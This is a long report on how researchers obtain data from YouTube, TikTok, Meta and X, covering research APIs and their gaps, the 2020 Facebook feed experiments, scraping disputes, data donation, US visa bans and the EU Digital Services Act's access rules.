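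A TikTok spokesman again said that the guidelines were meant to prevent bullying, and added that TikTok had stopped using some of them and had apparently never applied others (The New Economy's *TikTok told moderators to suppress posts by the ‘ugly, poor and disabled’*). His statement implies that TikTok had used at least some of the guidelines, but does not specify which ones, in which countries or for how long. Kentucky's later complaint alleged a similar bias in the recommender itself. MPR News' *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) described the alleged bias as boosting "attractive" people.

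A YouTube creator can see the yellow icon on a demonetised video and appeal. A TikTok user with few views would have struggled to tell a moderator's decision from bad luck, because reach on the app varies so much. Even the recommender's code might have shown only a switch for limiting a video's reach. The reasons for using it were in the instructions to moderators, so an audit of visibility also needs those instructions and a log of moderators' decisions.

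### What advertisers reward and punish

A recommender that learns from what people watch, share and comment on can promote a provocative video even when advertisers refuse to appear beside it. People who blame commercial motives for the spread of extreme videos and people who blame them for the suppression of legitimate ones can therefore both be right, because they are describing different parts of the platform.

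Pressure from advertisers can protect users. It gave YouTube a reason to act against hate videos, and demonetisation can stop hateful videos from earning money when they don't quite break the rules for removal. Blocking hate terms in Google Ads may also make it harder for hate groups to recruit. Peter Simi, a professor at Chapman University who studies hate movements, told The Markup that a neo-Nazi group had bought advertisements in gun magazines in the 1980s to find members. He thought such targeting could be even more successful now.

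A rule designed to avoid embarrassment can also penalise people who discuss their own lives, such as a survivor of abuse or a gay teenager. Creators may change what they say to keep their income. Ma and Kou (2021), in *How advertiser-friendly is my video?*, describe demonetisation as a punishment that deprives creators of future income, although YouTube presents it as a judgement about whether a video suits advertisers. Some news sites have similarly complained that brand-safety lists removed advertisements from articles about Black Lives Matter.

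Nandini Jammi, who advises companies on where their advertisements appear, objected that Google had failed to keep up with the keywords used by hate groups, and that secret blocklists were taking money away from important conversations. A poorly maintained list can cause both problems, because it can miss hateful videos and block harmless ones.

Advertisers also disagree about what they want to avoid. Jay Tandan, a marketing manager at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, wanted to reach people interested in Black Lives Matter and said Google's block "handcuffs us". A skincare company hired the YouTube creator Jada Jones after she posted a fundraising video for the movement. Each brand can decide whether to advertise on videos that YouTube marks with a yellow icon. When Google blocks a keyword for everyone, even companies that want to support the subject lose that choice.

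## Access on the company's terms: research interfaces and a joint experiment

The simplest way to get data from a platform is to ask the company for it. YouTube and TikTok both run application programming interfaces (APIs) that let researchers' software request information about videos and accounts. The companies decide whom to admit, what data the APIs return and what people may do with it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further in 2020 and let outside academics help design experiments on its users' feeds.

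### What YouTube and TikTok offer

Anyone who registers can use YouTube's Data API. By default, Google allows 100 search requests a day, plus 10,000 units for other requests, and a simple look-up uses one unit. Each search request returns up to 50 videos and a search returns at most 500 in total, so a full search takes ten requests.

Academics can get a larger allowance through the YouTube Researcher Program, which began in July 2022. It accepts students and staff of accredited universities in 60 countries and lets them study any topic, according to YouTube's *How it works*. A separate programme, described in Google's *Researcher Engagement*, covers YouTube and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations in the EU, including those outside universities. This second programme also allows some scraping of YouTube's public pages, according to the *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms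 (2025)* by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based campaign group.

Researchers must apply to use TikTok's Research API. TikTok's *Research Tools* lists conditions that include a research proposal, evidence of ethical review, disclosure of funding and independence from commercial interests. Academics can apply from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and researchers in Brazil can apply to study young people's safety online. An approved team of up to ten people shares 1,000 requests a day, each returning up to 100 records, according to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

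Non-profit groups outside universities have to use TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment instead. They write programs that run on TikTok's system, where the company checks every script, blocks downloads and releases only totals. TikTok was the only platform in Democracy Reporting International's comparison that gave academics and other researchers different tools. One advantage of the environment is that it allows analysis of videos by minors, which the ordinary API leaves out (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025, *TikTok's Research API*).

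The table below compares the main data and conditions, drawing on TikTok's *Codebook*, YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions* and Democracy Reporting International's comparison.

| | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Data on videos | Title, description, upload date, views, likes | Description, hashtags, music, country, some transcripts, views, likes, comments, shares |
| Data on accounts | Subscribers and total views | Profile, followers, public lists of liked and reposted videos |
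| Stored data | Refresh every 30 days until the final analysis | Refresh every 30 days, and certify deletion |
| Before publication | Send YouTube a copy, if possible seven days ahead | Give TikTok seven days to check for privacy risks |

YouTube says it has no editorial say over what researchers publish, but it forbids them to share the data, so a critic can't check a study's calculations against the same records. TikTok's refresh rule makes it hard to keep evidence that has disappeared from the app. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, argue that such terms often make research less valid and harder to replicate.

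Journalists may struggle to meet the conditions even where no rule excludes them. Most applications require a fixed timetable, a funding source and a detailed method, which a reporter following a developing story may not have. YouTube's open API is easier for them to use, as long as 100 searches a day are enough.

### What the interfaces leave out

Neither API provides exposure data, ranking scores or content removed by moderators. A researcher could use TikTok's API to list Georgescu's public videos and add up their views. But she couldn't tell how many of those views came from the For You feed, how many people had skipped the videos, or what score the recommender had given them. YouTube's API also doesn't show whether a video earns advertising money, so researchers can't use it to settle arguments about demonetisation.

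YouTube's API used to give researchers a rough view of recommendations. They could enter a video and get a list of related ones, and some teams followed these lists from video to video. YouTube withdrew this feature in 2023.

Removed videos are hard to study even for researchers who collect data every day. TikTok takes up to 48 hours to add a new video to the API, and its software removes most of the violating videos it catches before anyone watches them, so those videos never reach researchers. When a video disappears later, researchers can't tell from either API whether the platform removed it or the owner deleted it.

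### YouTube searches that lose videos

Public data could still answer simpler questions, such as how many videos about an election appeared each day. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) tested whether researchers could use YouTube's search to answer even these. Every week for six months from April 2024, they searched for the same 11 subjects, including "Ukraine war", "Obesity", "Eurovision" and "Mukbang" (videos of people eating large meals).

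To get round the 500-result limit, the researchers ran a separate search for each day of uploads since 15 October 2023. The first weekly round therefore needed more than 2,000 requests, which would have used up three weeks of the default allowance, so the test was not possible without extra quota.

The search returned far more recent videos than older ones. For "Ukraine war" and "Mukbang", it returned about 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for each earlier day. Most or all of the missing videos were still on YouTube. Someone who plotted these results by date would see an apparent surge of interest in the past three weeks, whenever they ran the search.

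Every five weeks, Rieder and colleagues repeated the same search for videos about the June 2024 European Parliament elections, always covering the month before the vote ended. The counts below include only videos whose title, description or tags matched the subject.

| Search date | Matching videos found |
|---|---|
| 10 June | 2,105 |
| 15 July | 1,246 |
| 19 August | 500 |
| 23 September | 491 |
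| 28 October | 485 |

The losses included five of the ten most viewed videos in the June results. All five were missing from August onwards, although they remained online. A researcher who began studying the Romanian vote of 24 November 2024 two months after it took place would probably have missed most of the relevant videos in the same way.

The same search returned different videos even when repeated soon afterward. A search for "Mukbang" videos from a single week found 2,407. A week later, the same search found only 775 of those, plus 1,510 others from the same days. For "chatgpt" videos from a single day, the researchers collected 456 with one search and 773 with ten searches in a row.

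Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, found similar instability in searches for much older events, such as the 2014 World Cup and the Brexit referendum. He repeated his searches about every five days for 12 weeks in 2025. To compare two sets of results, he divided the number of videos in both sets by the number in either:

J = videos in both sets / videos in at least one set.

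If two searches each return 500 videos and share 231, J is 231/769, or 0.30. The lowest J between the first results and those from 12 weeks later was about 0.30. The results for the Higgs boson, the smallest of his six topics, stayed much more alike.

The number of results changed much less than the videos themselves. Searches for Brexit always returned between 478 and 573 videos, so a researcher who checked only the count might not notice that many of the videos had changed. The cap on results can't explain this, because Efstratiou searched hour by hour and no hour returned more than 31 videos. He suspects that the API samples videos based on interest in the topic over time, but only YouTube could confirm that.

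Researchers can reduce the problem by searching early and often, combining the results and removing irrelevant videos. They can also start from a list of channels, since Efstratiou found that requests for known videos were more reliable than searches. But a list made in advance will miss a newcomer who suddenly attracts a large audience. A second team usually can't get the first team's videos by repeating the search, and YouTube forbids researchers to share their data.

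YouTube advertises access to metadata "across the entire public YouTube corpus". Rieder and colleagues consider that true only in theory. A researcher can look up any public video, but must first know that it exists.

### Missing videos and wrong counts on TikTok

TikTok's API has had problems with the videos it returns and the figures attached to them. In 2024 Pearson and colleagues compared the API's counts of views, likes and comments with those on TikTok's pages and found systematic differences. The errors affected research on that year's European elections, and TikTok appeared to fix them in September 2024, according to Entrena-Serrano and colleagues.

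TikTok's help page says that the API searches archived data and that some counts can take up to ten days to update. This delay could explain a low view count on a new video, but it would make little difference to a video that had stopped attracting viewers months earlier.

A video that the API doesn't return is harder to interpret. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that the API delivered at most 65 per cent of the 72,000 videos requested for a large sample. According to TikTok's documentation, a response may fall short because some videos are private or deleted, so errors may account for few of the missing videos. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* describes a more obvious fault. Requests for some dates, mostly between 2021 and mid-2022, produced a server error and no videos, but still used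 up the researcher's daily quota.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, working with the campaign group AI Forensics, could check the API for real errors because they already knew which videos it should return. TikTok users had donated their viewing records, which listed about 260,000 videos. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The researchers looked for those videos on TikTok's website and found that about 36 per cent were no longer public.

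Part of the remaining gap arose because the researchers had requested 100 videos at a time, and if one had been deleted, the API sometimes left out others that were still public. They recovered over 12,000 by trying again in new batches or requesting videos one by one. About 32,000 were left, and checking each of them twice at the limit of 1,000 requests a day would have taken 64 days.

About one in eight of the donated videos was public but unavailable through the API. These included almost 10,000 advertisements and videos by Canadian creators, whom the API excludes, according to TikTok's documentation. Videos from TikTok's own accounts were also missing, including one with more than 30 million views in which the company's chief executive responded to the American bill to ban the app. The researchers found no explanation for roughly 15,000 of the missing videos.

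A second test suggested that the problem extended beyond the donors. In May 2025 the researchers took 339 creators from the German For You feed and requested ten random videos by each. They got all ten for 69.3 per cent of the creators and none for five (1.5 per cent), including the British newspaper *The Sun*, which had 30 million followers.

Gaps like these can distort a study more than random losses would. Someone measuring how much advertising appears in donated feeds could badly undercount it by dropping every video the API couldn't describe. TikTok agreed to meet the researchers but had not publicly explained the inconsistencies when they published their report. Their dashboard checked ten missing videos every day for a month, and most stayed unavailable throughout.

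### Who gets in

Many researchers never get the access they would need to find these faults. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, who study access under the Digital Services Act (DSA), report acceptance rates that the companies disclosed under the EU's code on disinformation.

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 34% | 76% |
| YouTube | 33% | 61% |

The rise could mean that the companies became more generous, that applicants learned what to write, or that people with weak chances stopped applying. The disclosures don't include common reasons for rejection, so outsiders can't tell which. They also can't follow the trend, because the large platforms stopped reporting these figures after withdrawing from the commitments that required them.

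Researchers who shared their experiences with Klinger and colleagues had waited an average of 32 days for TikTok's decision and 13 days for YouTube's. The TikTok average comes from only 13 applications, and the YouTube average from only three. TikTok tells applicants to expect an answer within about four weeks.

A rejected applicant cannot appeal to an independent body and would have to go to court. *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok*, published by New York University's research centre CSMaP, argued that a third party should mediate between platforms and researchers. The EU's 2022 code on disinformation included plans for a similar independent body to help vet researchers, but all the large platforms that had signed up to this commitment withdrew from it in January 2025.

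### The right to public data

Article 40(12) of the DSA makes this kind of access mandatory rather than voluntary. Very large online platforms must let eligible researchers obtain publicly accessible data without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. The research must help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU. Applicants don't have to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need.

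The platform decides, at least at first, whether an applicant qualifies. The right covers only public data, such as a video's text and number of likes. Exposure data and other internal records fall under a separate procedure, in which a national authority approves the researcher.

Even so, Article 40(12) gives researchers grounds to challenge much of what the tests found. A 48-hour delay is hard to call real time, and TikTok treats academics differently from other qualified researchers, a distinction the law doesn't make. Rieder and colleagues argue that YouTube's search is inadequate for the research the DSA is meant to support, because researchers can't assess the risks of videos they can't find.

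The European Commission has taken action over public data against several companies, but not Google. The shopping site AliExpress settled its case with binding commitments, which Democracy Reporting International cites as support for letting researchers collect public data automatically, including by scraping. The cases against three social media companies have gone as follows:

- X, formerly Twitter, received a fine of €120 million in December 2025. The decision also covered its misleading blue ticks and its poor archive of advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), it accepted X's plan for improving transparency and researchers' access in July 2026.
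- TikTok received a preliminary finding in October 2025 that it had failed to give researchers adequate access. When the Commission settled the advertising part of its case that December, it said the rest of the investigation would continue, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency*. The proceedings still covered data access in November 2026.
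- Meta received a similar finding on the same day, along with one about how users report illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced a binding settlement on reporting and appeals on 30 November 2026. It did not mention researchers' access.

The October findings concerned data anyone can see on the platforms, such as the number of likes or comments on a post, as Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains. The Commission objected that burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

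TikTok replied that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access to its tools. It also said that loosening its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the EU's data protection law, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both. Privacy is a serious concern even with public posts, which can reveal a person's religion or politics, but it doesn't explain why the API left out advertisements or a video by TikTok's own chief executive. Google's decision to let some researchers scrape YouTube also suggests that a platform can protect public data by setting conditions for researchers, without requiring all analysis to happen on its own computers.

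X's case will be the first test of whether a fine improves access. Applicants to X told Klinger and colleagues they had waited an average of 69 days for a decision, and Democracy Reporting International said a review could take more than eight months. If the action plan works, those waits should get much shorter.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Researchers cannot use an API to learn how changing a platform's recommender would affect people. Meta allowed academics to study this during the 2020 American presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team, and the first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

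Three of the papers reported experiments on people who had agreed to take part. Meta randomly assigned some of them to an altered feed for about three months and left the others with the usual one. The researchers surveyed participants and, with their consent, studied what they saw and did on the platforms.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. They analysed 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. The third experiment removed reshared posts.

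| Change to the feed | What changed in people's feeds or behaviour | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Less time on the platform, more political content and more from untrustworthy sources | No significant effect on polarisation |
| Fewer like-minded sources | More posts from other sources and less uncivil language | No measurable effect |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant effect on polarisation, but people knew less about the news |

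These experiments were much stronger than anything outsiders have managed on YouTube or TikTok. The participants were real users with their own accounts, and random assignment let researchers separate the effect of the feed from people's existing tastes. Liu and colleagues had to build an imitation of YouTube to separate the two.

The results don't show that social media has no effect on politics. Three months is short compared with the years many participants had already spent on Facebook. Their friends and the publishers they followed were also still using a platform built around the ordinary ranking. If Facebook had changed everyone's feed, publishers might have started writing different posts.

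### Independence by permission

Meta's employees handled the raw user data, and the outside academics depended on them for access. To guard against interference, the academics registered their plans before analysing the results, took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the papers' conclusions.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that it should not be a model for future cooperation. The academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. They also depended on its staff to know what data existed, which made it difficult to ask for records they didn't know the company kept.

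A later dispute showed why that dependence mattered. After the election, in the middle of the experiment, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 comment in *Science* that the change had reduced the misinformation seen by the control group, which used the normal ranked feed. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protected people from misinformation better than a chronological feed did.

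Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chronological feed contains 35 untrustworthy posts in every 1,000. The ordinary algorithm would show 40, but emergency measures reduce that to 30. An experiment run while the measures are in force would find that the algorithm shows fewer untrustworthy posts than a chronological feed. The same experiment run a few months earlier, before the measures, would have found that it shows more.

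In their reply, Guess and colleagues stood by their results and said they had warned in the original paper that the findings might differ in other circumstances. Random assignment gives a fair comparison between the feeds people actually had in late 2020, but it can't show how the chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's usual one. The criticism applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy sources. It doesn't settle whether a longer study under the ordinary ranking would have found an effect on people's opinions.

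The academics could have tested this if Meta had given them a dated list of ranking changes and run the old version for a random group of participants. But running the old version would have shown some people more false claims about an election when Meta considered those claims dangerous enough to suppress. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary by researchers involved in EU policy, cites the Meta project as an example of how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias research done with a platform.

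### Why YouTube and TikTok have not followed

No comparable experiment on YouTube's or TikTok's recommender is publicly known, and the companies have little incentive to offer one. In Meta's study, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platform. A similar drop in viewing time would reduce a video company's advertising income, and the experiment might also produce evidence for its critics. American lawsuits have already quoted TikTok's internal research, so its lawyers would have reason to be wary of further studies.

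Meta also got limited credit for taking part, because critics questioned both the arrangement and one of the results most favourable to the company. Klinger and colleagues say that platforms have since largely stopped collaborating with researchers and that the period of voluntary access is over. According to the commentary on the DSA, platforms have been reluctant to share data directly and have occasionally hinted at legal action against researchers and campaign groups.

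Facebook could sort posts from a user's friends and chosen pages by date, but most videos in TikTok's For You feed come from strangers. Almost nobody would want to watch a feed of the newest videos from all of TikTok, so comparing it with the For You feed would reveal little. Researchers could instead make the comparison with the feed without profiling that EU law already requires.

YouTube and TikTok already know how to run such experiments, since Google has run live tests of ranking models and TikTok has used a control group to test its measures against repetition. An outside team would need the company to randomly assign consenting adults to groups, keep a record of ranking changes and share data on what the participants were shown.

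## Research without the platform's consent: scraping, browser extensions and data donation

Researchers can collect data without relying on a company's interface by scraping public pages, asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or asking users for copies of their own records. The company then has no say over who does the research or what they study. But it can close the researchers' accounts or sue them, and scraping usually breaks its terms of service.

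YouTube's terms of December 2023 forbid people to access the service "using any automated means (such as robots, botnets or scrapers)". They make exceptions for public search engines and for anyone with YouTube's written permission. TikTok's November 2023 terms for American users forbade them to "use automated scripts to collect information from or otherwise interact with the Services". Read literally, both rules also forbid most sock-puppet audits.

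Breaking a platform's terms of service is mainly a matter of contract. Christian Sandvig and colleagues warned in a 2014 paper that automated audits might be a crime, and Sandvig later challenged the American computer-crime law in court. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract, and few research groups can afford to fight a large one in court.

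### Two browser extensions that Facebook opposed

In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, began studying how Instagram ranks posts. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the posts in their feeds to the group's database. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if they left text out of their posts. Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, denied both claims and said the research was flawed, but did not list the flaws.

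In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated data collection. It also said the extension violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by collecting data about people whose pictures appeared in volunteers' feeds but who had never agreed to take part. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data, though its media partners kept anonymised versions. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had not threatened to sue and had tried to find a way for the project to continue.

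Facebook's privacy objection had some basis, because sending personal data to a server counts as processing them under the GDPR. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted other people's data as soon as they reached its server, and it published its code so that anyone could check. Its answer would have been stronger if the extension had removed those data on the volunteers' computers. But the GDPR allows some processing without consent, so the lack of consent did not by itself make the project illegal, and no court ever considered whether it was.

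Facebook had a weaker case against New York University. The university's Ad Observatory project used an extension called Ad Observer to collect the advertisements that Facebook and YouTube showed to volunteers, in order to study how platforms decide who sees which advertisement, especially in politics. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and their access to the platform. According to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*, the company said the extension was designed to evade its detection systems and scraped usernames, advertisements and links to user profiles.

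According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the extension read only the contents of an advertisement's frame and did not collect comments or other details about users. The two descriptions can both be true if the usernames belonged to advertisers. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* argued that they did, and pointed out that Facebook kept those advertisers' information in its own advertising archive.

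A Facebook spokesman compared the project to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had led to a $5 billion fine. An academic's quiz app had collected data about the friends of people who used it, and a political consultancy obtained the data. Companies have good reason to fear a repeat, and they can't trust everyone who claims to be doing research. But those friends were private individuals who did not know about the app, whereas an advertiser has paid to show its name and message to strangers.

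Facebook also said that it had acted in line with the privacy programme required by an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Two days after the ban, Levine (2021), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In this letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine called the suggestion that the order had required the ban "inaccurate" and noted that the company had since admitted that it had not. A U.S. Senate (2021) letter to Facebook quotes another passage, in which Levine explained that the order allowed exceptions "for good-faith research in the public interest".

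The FTC's letter removed one of Facebook's justifications but did not restore the researchers' accounts. The ban also affected research beyond the extension. Laura Edelson, who led the project, said her team had used its access to study Facebook's apparent amplification of partisan misinformation.

### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a campaign group that publishes research on hate and false information online. For one report, it examined 100 paying accounts on Twitter, now X, and found that the company had failed to act on 99 per cent of their hate speech, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. CCDH scraped posts for some of its work, and X accused it of using someone else's login to get data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media for businesses.

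X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, alleging breach of contract and violation of the computer-crime law, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that supported CCDH in court. In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case (*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd*, 2024). He used a California law that lets courts quickly reject suits designed to silence people on matters of public interest. MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* quotes his conclusion that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech".

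X appealed, arguing that its real complaint was about data security. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that the company also described CCDH as an activist organisation that was not gathering news and had manipulated the data to damage X's business. A company may reasonably object to someone using another customer's login, whatever they do with the data. Scraping public posts is different because anyone could already read them.

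X also had trouble connecting the scraping to its losses. Suppose a group scrapes a million public posts, which costs the platform $50 in computing, and then publishes a report that leads advertisers to cancel $5 million of business. The scraping itself caused only the $50 loss. If a court awarded the whole amount for breach of contract, the company would collect damages for criticism without having to prove it was false. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and other civil liberties groups made a similar objection, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

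As of the start of October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had heard the appeal but apparently had not ruled. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. A victory for CCDH would make it harder to use such suits against critics, but platforms might still be able to sue over the cost of the scraping alone or block the software that does it.

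### How data donation works

Data donation avoids many of these disputes because it starts with records that users have a legal right to obtain. It usually takes four steps:

1. The user asks the platform for a copy of their personal data. The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to this, and the company normally has a month to respond. YouTube and TikTok both let users make the request online.
2. The user downloads the export file. On TikTok it contains a list of videos with the time each one appeared, along with likes, searches and followed accounts. It can also contain private messages and login records.
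3. Software removes whatever the study doesn't need, such as names, messages and the addresses of internet connections. This is safest on the user's own device, where the user can check what is left before anyone else sees it.
4. The user agrees to take part and uploads the remaining data. Researchers then look up the videos from their links to find out what they were about.

The third step removes the most serious objection to AlgorithmWatch's extension, because other people's details never have to leave the donor's computer. The last step can make researchers dependent on the company again, because an export may give only a link to a video. They then have to scrape the video's page or use TikTok's Research API, which at first returned nothing for more than a quarter of the videos in one set of donated histories.

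Data donation works particularly well for TikTok. Most people use TikTok on a phone, where a browser extension can't record the app. TikTok also plays one video at a time, so the donated viewing history includes videos the user quickly skipped and is a fairly good record of what the user was shown. A YouTube history leaves out the suggestions a user ignored, but extensions such as the one Chen and colleagues used in 2020 can record them.

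### What donated TikTok histories show

Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024) collected 9.2 million TikTok recommendations from 347 users who donated their data for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*. Donors spent more time on TikTok per day the longer they had been using it, but their attention to the videos, as the researchers measured it, stayed about the same. They also liked a larger share of videos from accounts they followed than from other accounts.

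The rise in daily use might mean that TikTok got better at holding people's interest as it learned about them, but it might also partly reflect who donated their data. Someone who tried the app for a month, got bored and deleted it was unlikely to answer a request for data years later, so the sample would contain too many people whose use had grown.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used donated histories to estimate how much of the feed responds to what a user does. They divided recommendations into exploitation, where TikTok uses what it has learned about someone's interests, and exploration, where it tries something else. They attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the first thousand videos a user saw to exploitation. They also examined how liking videos, following accounts and watching for longer influenced recommendations.

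A match between a recommendation and a user's past behaviour can be a coincidence. Someone who likes a football video during the World Cup will probably see another soon, but so will almost everyone else. Vombatkere and colleagues therefore compared real users' histories with those of bots and with randomised ones. TikTok could have chosen some of the other 50 to 70 per cent of videos using information missing from the export, such as what similar users had watched, rather than at random.

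### What donated data leave out

Volunteers are rarely typical users. They have to hear about the study, trust the researchers and be willing to deal with an export file. People who watch material they are ashamed of may be the least willing to share their data. Weighting the sample by age or sex can't correct for this if these users differ from others of the same age and sex.

Small samples can also miss rare harms. If one user in 1,000 had a feed full of videos about self-harm, a random sample of 347 users would have a 71 per cent chance of including no such user.

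The platform decides what goes into the export, and some important details are missing. TikTok's list gives the time when each video appeared but not how long the user watched it, so researchers have to estimate that from when the next one appeared. If one video appears at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, the user probably watched the first for 12 seconds. But if the next one appears at 07:30 the following morning, the user almost certainly put the phone down. Researchers must choose a cut-off for such gaps, which affects any estimate of viewing time.

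An export also can't include videos the platform never showed the donor. Suppose a donor's history contains 300 videos about an election and none about one candidate. The recommender may have given that candidate's videos low scores, moderators may have made them ineligible for the feed, or the candidate may have posted very little. Researchers could check public pages to see how much the candidate posted, but they would need the company's records to distinguish the other two explanations.

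### A legal safe harbour

Some researchers want a safe harbour, a rule that would protect them from legal action if they met certain conditions. After the FTC rejected Facebook's explanation in 2021, Alex Abdo of the Knight Institute called on the company to add an exception to its terms for research that "protects privacy and serves the public interest", according to Verdict. The company could introduce a voluntary exception quickly, but it could also withdraw it. AlgorithmWatch noted that Facebook could change its terms with 30 days' notice.

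Legislation would offer firmer protection. In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), Abdo and others at the Knight Institute proposed a law to protect researchers and journalists who collect data in the public interest and take care to protect users' privacy. American senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which included a safe harbour, in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither version became law.

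The main difficulty is deciding whom the law should cover. A law covering only universities would have left out AlgorithmWatch and CCDH. A law that excluded activists would let a company use X's argument against almost any critic and force a long court case about the critic's motives. It would be easier to set conditions on the research itself, such as collecting only public or donated data, removing personal details and not overloading the service. Those conditions would also address the privacy problem directly, since a careless university can expose people's data as easily as a careless campaign group.

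### Visa bans and deportation

A safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits by companies, but since late 2025 some have faced action from the American government. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced this action to a policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025. The policy restricted visas for foreigners whom the government considered responsible for censoring Americans. Technology companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners. Under an internal cable that December, consular officers were to look for H-1B applicants who had worked in areas such as fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and try to find them ineligible.

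On 23 December, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States. He accused them of leading efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints they oppose". They were the former European Commissioner Thierry Breton, CCDH's chief executive Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Rubio had also declared that Ahmed, a permanent US resident, could be deported.

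The government's description has some basis in what these people did. Breton had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, of penalties under European law. CCDH pressed platforms and advertisers to act on its findings, and Melford's organisation rated news sites for their risk of disinformation. But a campaign group can't fine a platform or order it to remove anything, and in the United States the constitution protects attempts to persuade a company or its advertisers. The cable also covered people whose jobs involved no campaigning.

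The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. It said that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking publicly or avoided conferences, and that it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On 14 July the court put the policy on hold while the case continues, finding that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by penalising people for their views. The coalition then asked the judge to clarify the order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

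On 8 September Judge Loretta Preska in New York dismissed Ahmed's separate suit because a recent appeal ruling meant she had no jurisdiction, though she said he "very well may have valid causes of action" (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the order against detaining him in force for five more business days to give him time to appeal. He asked her to extend it, according to CCDH (Sarah K, 2026, *We will not be silenced*). Preska also remarked that Rubio had "without a hint of irony" justified deporting Ahmed for his advocacy as a defence of free expression.

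## Legally compelled access: the DSA's vetted-researcher procedure

Scraped pages and donated histories leave out records that only the platform holds, such as what it showed all its users and the results of its internal tests. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a Digital Services Coordinator order a very large online platform to give such records to researchers the coordinator has approved. The European Commission set out the details in a delegated act, a law that supplements the DSA, and researchers have been able to apply since 28 October 2025. By mid-September 2026, the coordinators had not approved any applications.

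### From the catalogue to the application

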